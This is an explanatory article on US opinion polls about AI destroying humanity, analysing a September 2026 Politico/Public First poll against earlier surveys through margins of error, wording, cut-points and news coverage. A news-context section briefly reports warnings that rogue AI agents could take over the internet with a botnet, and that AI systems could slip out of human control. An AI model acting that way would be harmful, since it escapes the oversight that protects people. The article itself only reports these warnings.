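# The 2026 Politico/Public First poll on AI destroying humanity, compared with earlier US polls

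## What a poll percentage on AI extinction measures

Since 2023, American pollsters have regularly asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out humanity. An extinction question may ask whether this could happen, how likely it is, or how much it worries people. News reports usually give one percentage, the headline share, which the pollster or a reporter has often calculated by adding the percentages for several answer options.

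The headline percentages vary widely. In 2023, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The polling company YouGov found 46% at least somewhat concerned about it, Monmouth University (2023) found 55% worried, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by Daily Sabah found 61% agreeing that AI poses risks to humanity. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* gave a figure of 76% of voters. In 2026, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of voters called extinction likely. In September, the news outlet Politico and the London firm Public First found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk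 AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 73%.

Public opinion does not change that fast. Most of these figures come from different questions, and the pollsters reached different kinds of people in different ways.

### From a question to a headline share

A pollster first picks a population, such as all adults or only registered voters, and interviews a sample of it. The people who answer never match that population exactly, so the pollster weights their answers. If adults under 30 make up 10% of the sample but 20% of the population, each of their answers counts double. In April 2023 YouGov weighted by gender, age, race, education, party, voter registration and past voting. Weighting corrects imbalances in the traits it uses but does much less about others. If people who like technology are more willing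 to fill in online surveys, for example, matching the sample to the census by age and schooling may leave most of that bias in place.

The percentage also depends on the question itself. The question may specify a time horizon, such as ten years or a century, or leave it open. Respondents may answer on a verbal scale ("very likely", "somewhat concerned") or a numeric one (percentages or odds). A question about the dangers of AI may also influence answers to the next question, which pollsters call a question-order effect.

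Finally, someone must choose a cut-point, the place on the scale above which answers count toward the headline percentage. Suppose a sample of Americans answers an invented question, "How likely is it that AI will someday destroy humanity?", as follows:

| Answer | Share | Headline share if this is the lowest answer included |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 8% | 8% |
| Very likely | 12% | 20% |
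| Somewhat likely | 24% | 44% |
| Slightly likely | 26% | 70% |
| Not at all likely | 18% | – |
| Don't know | 12% | – |

A reporter could accurately write, from the same set of answers, that one American in five thinks AI is very likely to destroy humanity or that seven in ten think it at least slightly likely. The choice of which answers to count affects real polls too. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were "very" concerned with the 35% who were "somewhat" concerned, so counting only the first group would have produced a headline of 38%.

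The reported percentage also depends on how the pollster handles "don't know" answers. If the pollster excludes the 12% in the table who didn't know and recalculates, 44% becomes 50%. Pollsters also influence how many people say they don't know. Monmouth's interviewers read out four degrees of worry over the telephone and recorded "don't know" only when a respondent volunteered it, and the share rounded to zero. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 17% were unsure. Some of Monmouth's respondents were probably undecided too, but picked one of the four answers offered.

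Journalists can change the meaning further. Politico's respondents rated the size of a risk, but Common Dreams reported the result as fear in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Hill wrote that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. The question had asked how concerned they were, and 33 of the 76 points came from people who were "somewhat" concerned, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, advise readers to check the detailed results for this reason. Their example is a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits, and 43% thought the two were equal. A report that said only that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one would omit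 the largest group.

### Samples and the margin of error

How a pollster finds respondents determines what it can claim from the statistics. For a probability sample, the pollster draws at random from a set that covers nearly the whole population, such as residential addresses or telephone numbers. Many such samples now come from standing panels that answer online. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* (2023) notes that researchers know the chance of selecting each address or number, but not the chance that the person selected will join the panel or keep answering surveys.

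An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. The pollster picks respondents from the pool and weights them to resemble the population. YouGov works this way, drawing a random sample from a large Census Bureau survey and looking for panel members who match it. The method is cheap and common. Of the 112 studies of opinion on AI that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, only 18% used probability samples.

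Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases the conclusion in its title on 29,937 interviews from the summer of 2021, in which three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples answered the same questionnaire. The result is a reason to trust opt-in figures less, but it does not show how far a particular extinction figure is off, or in which direction. Measuring that error would require a correct answer to compare with, and no census records how many Americans fear AI.

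The number that usually accompanies a poll is its margin of error, the range within which random sampling alone would usually move a result. "Usually" conventionally means 95 samples in 100. For a simple random sample,

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the estimate that takes in 95% of samples. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the formula yields 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. The margin is widest at 50%, and pollsters generally quote that widest value for the whole poll. At a share of 9% it shrinks to 1.8 points. Larger samples help less and less: as AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) points out (AAPOR is the American Association for Public Opinion Research), going from 1,000 respondents to 2,000 takes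 only about a point off.

Weighting widens a poll's margin of error because the result then depends heavily on a few people with large weights. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect and multiply the margin by its square root. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for a panel survey of 1,330 adults, which raises the margin from 2.7 points under the simple formula to about 3.5. Monmouth's adjustment for design effects was larger, raising the margin for its 805 respondents from 3.5 points to 5.7. The Politico poll's published margin of 2.2 points for 2,064 people matches the simple formula, with no visible allowance for weighting. Comparing the published margins therefore overstates the difference in precision between the Politico and Monmouth polls.

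The margin is even harder to justify for opt-in panels. The formula assumes random selection, and AAPOR's explanation states that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in surveys. Professional guidance is inconsistent, however. AAPOR's guidance on precision for such samples (2016) listed the simple formula among four commonly used approaches, while Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quoted other AAPOR advice that calls such a margin "misleading". Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* (2018) says that a margin for an opt-in sample can be meaningful but depends on modelling assumptions about what repeated samples would look like.

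Even a valid margin of error covers only random sampling error. It does not account for people the pollster could not reach or who declined to answer. Gallup notes that opt-in panels miss some groups altogether, and that these gaps are hard to define or measure. The margin also excludes the effects of wording, question order and the choice of cut-point. In the invented table, moving the cut-point by one step changed the headline share by 12 to 26 points, compared with a sampling margin of 3 points for a poll of 1,000 people.

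### Possibility, likelihood, size of risk, worry and priority

Extinction questions also differ in what people have to judge. A question that uses "could" is about possibility, so anyone who puts the chance above zero ought to agree. Only 10% of respondents in YouGov's April 2023 poll said it was impossible for AI to end the human race.

In the same poll, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity. That question had no deadline, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future. Elsey and Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, set deadlines, and the share who thought extinction likely was more than twice as high for fifty years as for ten.

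The size of a risk depends on both how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. A 5% chance of a plane crash is a much bigger risk than a 5% chance of rain. Someone who sees a "moderate risk" that AI will destroy humanity may therefore still think it unlikely, so Politico's 63% cannot be read as the share of respondents who expect it to happen.

Worry is harder to measure. Elsey and Moss observe that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction from AI might mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious. To isolate the feeling, they asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI in general, and 72% answered only a little or not at all. Many polls combine worry and possibility in one question. Monmouth asked how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat" to the existence of the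 human race. People can worry about a possible threat without predicting that everyone will die.

Priority is about what should come first. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Answers about priority depend a good deal on the form of the question. When Elsey and Moss asked in June 2023 whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", a majority agreed, though most adults did not actively worry about AI. Respondents can agree that something should be a priority without ranking it against other issues, but naming only two top issues means leaving others off.

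One person can give different answers to all of these questions without contradicting herself. A nurse might think there is a 3% chance that AI will destroy humanity this century. She would say that this could happen but isn't likely. She would still call the risk significant, because 3% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. She is somewhat concerned when a pollster brings it up, but she seldom thinks about it otherwise, and she votes on the cost of health care. Politico and Quinnipiac would have counted her in their headline shares, but The Argument would not have.

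YouGov's April 2023 poll found the opposite pattern when it asked about an act of God. 62% thought one at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps believers trust God, or see no use in worrying about what they cannot prevent.

This explanation doesn't account for every gap. Early in the same survey, before naming any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Anyone who fears that nuclear war will end humanity has reason to fear that humanity will end, so some respondents must have reacted to the mention of a vivid cause. Elsey and Moss warn that questions on a topic so new to most people may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on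 AI, September 2023* (2023) goes further, calling survey results on extinction "striking but misleading" and doubting how far settled attitudes exist at all. The nurse's example shows that the figures can be reconciled, but it is unclear how many respondents reason as she does.

### Separating wording from change

Comparing different questions asked at nearly the same time helps show the effect of wording, since the public has had little time to change its mind. In a YouGov poll that ended on April 11, 2023, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Three days later, Elsey and Moss polled Americans and estimated the share at 9% for the next ten years. The 35-point gap must come from differences in the questions, answer scales and samples. A pollster can remove the effect of different samples by randomly dividing one sample and giving each part a different wording, as YouGov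 did that month with a question about pausing AI development.

To measure change, pollsters must ask the same question in the same words, with the same answer options, in the same way and to the same kind of sample at different dates, ideally after the same earlier questions. Monmouth asked about the threat to human existence in April 2015 and January 2023, and the worried share rose from 44% to 55%. Both figures are subject to sampling error. For two independent polls with margins of error m₁ and m₂, the margin on the difference is √(m₁² + m₂²), so two polls with 3-point margins must differ by more than about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The later Monmouth poll had a margin of 5.7 points. If the earlier one's margin was as wide, the threshold would be about 8 points, and the rise of 11 points is more than that.

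Monmouth's 55% and Politico's 63% come from different years and different questions, so the 8 points between them could reflect a more worried public, a question that was easier to agree with, or both. Repeated questions are also scarce. When Dreksler and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2025, they knew of no long-running US tracker of attitudes to AI.

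## The September 2026 Politico/Public First poll

Public First interviewed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, and Politico published the results on September 16. One question asked how much risk respondents saw that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. They could answer that this was almost certain, that the risk was significant, moderate or very small, or that there was no risk. The 63% in the headlines combines the top three answers. Public First had asked Americans a different question about extinction in March 2023, so its two results do not form a trend.

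### The news before the interviews

On the evening of September 8, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI. His post accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw his posts, while Hopkins reported 104 million views, which can include repeat views by the same person. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

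On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The risks he listed included losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, highlighted the essay's more specific warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an attack would be a disaster, but far less severe than the destruction of humanity.

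OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon agreed that the industry should slow down and, like Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access to his company. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz noted that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. President Trump disagreed. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. *Anket*, a report on the poll by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, added that he thought a slowdown would give China an advantage.

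Public First began interviewing the next day. Many respondents had probably just heard people who build AI warn that it could kill everyone. A single poll cannot show whether their answers were settled opinions or reactions to the news. Repeated polls would be needed to tell.

### What the margin of error leaves out

The published margin of error, 2.2 percentage points, is the one that the simple formula gives:

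1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,064) = 0.0216

Allowing for weighting would raise it by an amount that depends on how much the weights differ. When the weights average one, statisticians approximate the design effect as 1 plus the variance of the weights.

A YouGov survey from January 2026 shows how much difference this can make. YouGov's *Policy Support* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.951 for the weights of its 1,131 respondents. The design effect is therefore about 1.90, and its square root is 1.38. Multiplying the simple margin of 2.9 points by 1.38 gives 4.0, the margin YouGov published. The gap between the simple and published margins was similar in an Economist/YouGov poll (2026).

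| Poll | Respondents | Simple formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| YouGov, January 2026 | 1,131 | 2.9 | 4 |
| The Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | 1,604 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

If Public First's weights varied as much as YouGov's did in January, a more accurate margin of error for the Politico poll would be about 3.0 points, because its 2,064 interviews would be about as informative as a random sample of 1,080 people. The range for the headline share would be roughly 60% to 66% instead of 61% to 65%, still a clear majority.

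Even the wider margin of error does not account for bias in who takes part. People who had followed the week's news may have been more willing to complete a survey about AI.

### The full set of answers

The Express Tribune, which carried Anadolu's English report, gave the shares for the top three answers. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), on the technology site Futurism, reported that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russia's state news agency, split this group into 15% who saw a small risk and 7% who saw none. Sputnik is a weak source on its own, but its other figures for this question match the English reports.

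| Answer | Share of all respondents | Headline share if this is the lowest answer included | The same, leaving out the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 37% | 44% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 63% | 74% |
| Very small risk | 15% | 78% | 92% |
| No risk | 7% | – | – |
| Unsure (by subtraction) | about 15% | – | – |

The don't-know share is what remains after subtracting the other answers from 100%, so rounding could put it off by a point or two.

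In the poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, but that majority includes the 26% who answered "moderate". Without them, the headline share would be 37%. Leaving out people who were unsure raises the 63% to 74% (63 of the remaining 85 points). Both calculations are legitimate, but a reporter who used the 74% figure would have to say that it describes only people who gave an opinion.

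The median answer among respondents with an opinion was "moderate". This is a fair summary of the poll, and it sounds less dramatic than most of the coverage. It is also hard to interpret, because "almost certain" describes a probability, while the other answers describe the size of a risk.

The share of Americans who consider extinction more likely than not is probably between 17% and 37%. The range is wide because "significant" could describe very different probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%, as two Anthropic employees do according to Sputnik, might call the risk moderate or significant. Someone who puts it at 60% would probably also choose "significant", since 60% is far from almost certain. The estimate assumes that people who expect extinction don't call the risk moderate, and that those who answered "almost certain" meant that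 extinction will happen. Some may have meant only that there is almost certainly a danger.

### Whether to pause AI development

Public First also asked respondents to choose between two positions on AI development. Forty-eight percent said that AI is already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said that development should continue because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The remaining 21% chose neither.

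Because both shares come from the same sample, the margin of error on the lead has its own formula:

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

With shares of 0.48 and 0.31, this gives 3.8 points, or about 5 after the same allowance for weighting as before. The 17-point lead is far larger.

It is less certain what the 48% wanted. Amodei had called for slower progress, not a halt, and neither position matched his. Respondents who agreed with him had to pick the closer one or decline to choose, so some of the 48% might have preferred a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published later that week, had a headline to the effect that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

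Of all respondents, 63% saw at least a moderate risk but only 48% chose the pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose the pause. The true share is probably higher, because some supporters of a pause may have thought the risk of extinction was very small and worried about jobs or fraud instead.

Respondents were more evenly divided when a question mentioned international competition. Sputnik reported that 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that was necessary to make the systems safer, while 37% would take risks to keep the country in the lead. The 6-point gap is only slightly larger than its weighted margin of error of about 5 points. The smaller lead suggests that support for a pause could shrink once opponents start talking about China, as Trump already had. But it does not prove that mentioning other countries changed people's minds,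 because the two questions differ in several ways.

### Harris and Trump voters

Both sides of the 2024 presidential election contained a majority who saw at least a moderate risk, but they differed more over what to do about it. The Express Tribune and Landymore gave these figures for people who had voted for the Democrat Kamala Harris or the Republican Donald Trump:

| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
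|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Neither position (by subtraction) | 21% | 14% | 16% |

The margins for these groups are wider. If each candidate's voters made up 30% of the sample, or about 620 people, the simple margin would be about 4 points for each group and 6 points for the difference between them. Weighting would raise the margin on the difference to about 8 points. The 10-point gap on risk would still be larger than chance alone would usually produce. Among Trump voters, the 4-point lead for a pause is within the margin of about 7 points, so the poll does not show which position was more popular with them.

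The gap on risk also depends on which answers are counted. According to Landymore, Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to answer "almost certain", so almost all of the 10-point difference must come from people who called the risk significant or moderate.

Among all adults, 21% chose neither position on a pause, compared with 14% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters. The remaining respondents, mostly people who did not vote, must therefore have chosen neither position more often. If they made up 40% of the sample, about 30% of them chose neither position and about 60% saw at least a moderate risk, similar to the share among Trump voters.

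### Whether AI leaders believe their own warnings

The pollsters also asked about the motives of AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity. About half of respondents thought these leaders genuinely believed it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The remaining quarter or so chose neither explanation.

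The marketing answer covers only one reason for doubt. That week, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya instead accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI (models that anyone can download and run) and concentrating economic power in Anthropic. A respondent who agreed with him might have chosen "marketing" as the closest available criticism. She might also have thought that Amodei believed what he said and would still gain from it.

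A respondent could also think that Altman and Amodei are sincerely afraid but mistaken. Landymore nevertheless took the 26% as a sign that most of the public accepted what AI leaders were saying. The extinction question is better evidence for that conclusion, since it asked people about their own view of the risk.

The question about the leaders' warnings may also have influenced the answers on extinction if it came first. Respondents would have rated the risk after reading that prominent people in the industry think AI could kill everyone.

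### How news outlets reported the result

Common Dreams' headline used the word "fear", but Landymore's went further and described most Americans as "terrified". Some of the 17% who answered "almost certain" may well have been terrified, but someone who sees a moderate risk of a distant event is not necessarily terrified. The word "now" in Landymore's headline also suggests that Americans had recently become more afraid, which one poll cannot show.

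Other changes were smaller. The Express Tribune and Landymore both rounded 63% up to "about two-thirds", which overstates it by nearly 4 points, more than the poll's margin of error. Landymore also wrote of a "moderate" chance instead of a moderate risk, and readers may take a moderate chance to mean something like one in three.

Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report contained two errors that were not in its English report. It put the share who saw a moderate risk at one third instead of 26%, which would have brought the headline share to 70%. It also said that 70% of Harris voters considered the risk moderate, when 70% was the share who considered it at least moderate.

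Sputnik reported the highest figure, saying that 78% of respondents saw some risk that AI would destroy humanity. The total is correct, but it includes the 15% who considered the risk very small. Landymore had grouped that 15% with the respondents who saw no risk, and contrasted both groups with the worried majority.

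## Public First's March 2023 poll of Americans

From March 8 to 19, 2023, three and a half years before the Politico poll, Public First interviewed 2,052 US adults online and asked them to estimate the risk that "an advanced AI causes humanity to go extinct in the next hundred ...". Respondents chose from a list of odds. In Public First's detailed tables, 26% chose 1 in 10 or higher and 37% chose 1 in 100 or higher.

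| Risk of extinction within a century | All adults | Aged 25–34 | Aged 65 and over | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 22% | 37% | 28% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 13% | 6% | 7% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 15% | 8% | 11% | 14% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| Over 1 in 2 | 7% | 9% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| Don't know | 28% | 16% | 33% | 31% | 26% |

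Among people who gave odds, the median answer was 1 in 100. The most common answer was 1 in 10,000, the lowest option. Public First didn't offer zero, so the people who chose 1 in 10,000 include those who thought AI could never cause extinction.

Younger adults gave higher odds. Of those aged 25 to 34, 38% chose 1 in 10 or higher, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. Party made almost no difference. Leaving out the unsure, 36% of both Republicans and Democrats chose 1 in 10 or higher. In 2026, Harris voters were 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk. The partisan gap may have grown since 2023, but the results are hard to compare because party supporters and a candidate's voters are different groups, and the two questions used different scales.

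In March 2023 the debate about extinction had barely reached the general public. ChatGPT was less than four months old, and a third of respondents had used it. OpenAI released GPT-4 halfway through the interviews. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development appeared three days after the interviews ended. Respondents in 2026 were polled just after a week of news about AI executives and researchers warning of disaster.

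The 2023 tables do not include a margin of error. The formula for a simple random sample gives 2.2 points, but it assumes that all respondents count equally. Public First interviewed 134 Hispanic adults and weighted them up to 378, so each counted as nearly three people on average. The differences in weight between ethnic groups alone produce a design effect of about 1.24 and a margin of 2.4 points. Weighting by age, education and state probably widened the margin further.

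Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) wrote up the poll for Public First in *What does the public think about AI?*, which has the same title as the later review by Dreksler and colleagues. Their summary gives the share who saw at least a 1 in 10 risk as "just over a quarter (19%)". The main text gives the correct figure, 26%, but wrongly describes it as a share of those who expressed an opinion. It is a share of all respondents, and the figure for those with an opinion is 36%. The 19% probably comes from leaving out one of the two 7% groups at the top of the scale.

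### Why some people chose very low odds

Public First asked people who had chosen 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 for their reasons, and let them pick several. The most popular reason, chosen by 53%, was that something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy human civilisation. Extinction from AI sounded like science fiction to 39% and weird to 16%.

None of these reasons is much of an argument about AI. Someone could think nuclear war is twice as likely as AI to destroy civilisation and still put the risk from AI at 1 in 10. Other reasons were more directly about AI. 34% did not believe it would be able to defeat human civilisation, and 28% did not believe it would want to. Only 9% doubted that anyone would develop advanced AI within a century.

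Dupont and colleagues called these answers "not necessarily reassuring", presumably because so few people expected the technology never to arrive. But a person who expects advanced AI within twenty years would still have good reason to choose odds as low as 1 in 10,000 if they think humans could easily defeat it.

Four percent said they had chosen their odds by mistake. Public First did not ask people at the other end of the scale, so it is unclear how many of the 7% who answered "over 1 in 2" had made the same mistake. Careless answers affect the result more in such a small group.

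Another table suggests some respondents were not reading closely. Public First asked which potential benefits of advanced AI were most important, but the answer options in the table are risks, apparently because of an error in the questionnaire. Seventeen percent picked an AI trying to take over or destroy human civilisation. Some of them may have noticed the error and named a risk anyway, or the table may have the wrong heading. AI Impacts suspects that surveys about AI get unusually many absurd answers, which would especially inflate small percentages.

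### AI beside other dangers

Before the extinction question, the tables list questions about seven dangers over the next fifty years. Public First asked how worried people were about each one, and which of them posed "a real risk" of a breakdown in human civilisation.

| Danger | Very worried | Very or somewhat worried | Real risk of a breakdown in civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major international war | 41% | 79% | 56% |
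| Terrorism | 41% | 78% | 44% |
| Nuclear war | 40% | 77% | 66% |
| Global pandemic | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Climate change | 37% | 66% | 47% |
| Artificial intelligence | 22% | 56% | 28% |
| Asteroid strike | 16% | 43% | 29% |

People were more worried about AI than about asteroids, by 13 points, but no more likely to think it could bring down civilisation. Much of the worry about AI must therefore have been about other risks. When Public First asked for the most important risks from advanced AI, 44% picked unemployment, 34% more dangerous military robots, 31% misinformation and 30% an AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation.

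The 56% is double the share who thought AI could cause even a breakdown, so a reporter who used it to measure fear of extinction would have overstated that fear. Any poll that asks whether people are worried without specifying what they are worried about has the same problem.

One 2023 survey found a median estimate of 15% for extinction by 2100, but AI Impacts argues that people's real estimates must be much lower, because they consider several other dangers bigger than AI. Public First's results support this for the typical respondent, since 72% did not select AI as a real risk to civilisation and the median estimate for extinction was 1%. But one respondent in seven put the risk at 1 in 2 or higher, so AI can rank low among the whole public even when a sizeable minority gives high odds.

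### What number "moderate" stands for

Comparing the 2023 odds with the 2026 headline share of 63% (74% excluding unsure respondents) requires deciding which odds count as "moderate".

| Lowest odds that count as "moderate" | 2023, all adults | Rise to 63% in 2026 | 2023, without the unsure | Rise to 74% in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 17 points | 64% | 10 points |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 26 points | 51% | 23 points |
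| 1 in 10 | 26% | 37 points | 36% | 38 points |
| 1 in 2 | 14% | 49 points | 19% | 55 points |

Among people with an opinion, the apparent rise could be anything from 10 to 55 points, depending on what chance "moderate" stands for, and no respondent in 2026 gave a number. Reporting that the share had more than doubled, from 26% to 63%, would require assuming without evidence that "moderate" means 1 in 10.

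The top row of the table is the hardest to defend. A 1 in 1,000 chance of AI killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and someone who thinks about risk this way might well call it moderate or worse. But most people probably don't do this calculation, and the 2026 poll also offered "very small", which is a more natural description of 1 in 1,000.

If opinions had not changed and the questions differed only in their answer options, the 74% of people with an opinion who saw at least a moderate risk would have to include everyone who would have chosen odds of 1 in 1,000 or higher, and more than a quarter of those who would have chosen 1 in 10,000. That is hard to believe. The switch from odds to words could explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it, unless the list of odds led people to choose lower numbers than they would have given unprompted.

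### How people turn words into numbers

The table also assumes that everyone draws the line in the same place. Research on probability words shows that they don't.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, described an early example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his staff wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When an official asked what this meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 in favour of an attack, and the highest was 80 to 20.

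Andrew and Michael Mauboussin found similar disagreement among the public in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018). They showed about 1,700 people online 23 common words and phrases in random order and asked what probability each one conveyed. Nearly everyone understood "always" the same way, but most answers for a "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%. The participants were volunteers, so the exact range may not hold for all Americans, but the sample alone can't explain a range this wide.

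In three experiments on environmental risks, Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people gave the same probability expression a higher number when the event was more severe, even though it was no more common (*Communicating Environmental Risks*, 2011). If "moderate" works the same way, a moderate risk of extinction would mean a higher probability than a moderate risk of a power cut.

Rarity has the opposite effect. Thomas Wallsten, Samuel Fillenbaum and James Cox found in *Base Rate Effects on the Interpretations of Probability and Frequency Expressions* (1986) that people gave the same expression a lower number when they thought the event was less common. Human extinction is extremely severe and has never happened, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

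These studies tested words for probability, but "moderate" in the 2026 poll described the size of a risk. A respondent might therefore take severity into account twice, in deciding what the word means and in deciding how big the risk is. Fewer people should choose "moderate" if they take it to mean a higher probability when the outcome is terrible, but more should if they count even a small probability of a terrible outcome as a moderate risk.

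Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report translated "significant" as "ciddi derecede yüksek", roughly "seriously high", so Turkish readers may have pictured a considerably larger risk than the respondents had in mind.

In the 2023 poll, 28% thought that AI posed a "real risk" to civilisation, and a similar share, 26%, put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10 or higher. If these were mostly the same people, many of them may have considered a risk "real" once its odds reached about 1 in 10. But the tables don't show how far the groups overlap, and a breakdown of civilisation within fifty years is a different outcome from extinction within a hundred. Public First could have settled this by asking the same people for both odds and a verbal rating.

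### Other differences between the two polls

The 2023 question covered a century, while the 2026 question was about whether AI would "eventually" destroy humanity. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity in 300 years should have chosen the lowest odds in 2023 but could have answered "almost certain" in 2026. Probably few people think that far ahead, but the lack of a time limit can only have increased the share who saw a risk.

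"Destroy humanity" is also broader than "go extinct". If AI killed most people and left a few million survivors living in ruins, many respondents would say it had destroyed humanity, even though humans would not be extinct.

The share who were unsure fell from 28% in 2023 to about 15% in 2026. The 2023 results suggest this is because it is easier to call a risk moderate than to choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, rather than because Americans have made up their minds about AI. Only 8% of the same 2023 respondents were unsure how worried they were about AI, so most of the 28% had some opinion about AI but balked at putting odds on extinction.

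Earlier questions may have affected the answers too. If the tables follow the order of the questionnaire, respondents in 2023 had already considered drone swarms assassinating people, a chatbot asking to be set free, and an AI trying to destroy civilisation, which may have raised their estimates. Being asked about nuclear war and pandemics could have lowered them by reminding people of dangers they considered more serious.

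### Comparisons that do not depend on "moderate"

The top of each scale offers a somewhat better comparison. In 2026, 17% of respondents answered "almost certain". Kent proposed that intelligence analysts use this phrase for a probability of about 93%, give or take 6 points. Ordinary people use it less precisely, but almost anyone who uses it for a probability must mean more than 50%. In 2023, only 7% of respondents put the risk above 50%.

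The 10-point difference is well beyond sampling error, and the smaller number of unsure respondents does not explain it. To close the gap, more than a third of the people who were unsure in 2023 would have had to believe that extinction was more likely than not, but only a tenth of those who gave odds believed this. Part of the difference could come from the longer time horizon, the broader word "destroy", or respondents who meant only that a danger almost certainly exists. The comparison still suggests that more Americans in 2026 than in 2023 expected AI to destroy humanity, though it cannot show how many more.

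Public First also asked about the pace of AI development in both polls. In 2023, 33% wanted to slow it down, 39% wanted to keep it about the same, 11% wanted to speed it up and 16% didn't know. In 2026, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. More people supported a pause in 2026 than a slowdown in 2023, even though a pause is more drastic. Support for a slowdown would have reached 48% in 2023 only if almost everyone who was undecided had favored it.

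This is fairly good evidence that people's preferences changed, but the wording of the 2026 question and its lack of a middle option may have contributed to the difference. AI was also advancing much faster by September 2026, so someone who was comfortable with the speed of development in March 2023 could have wanted a pause by then without becoming any more cautious.

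## Surveys that asked for a probability

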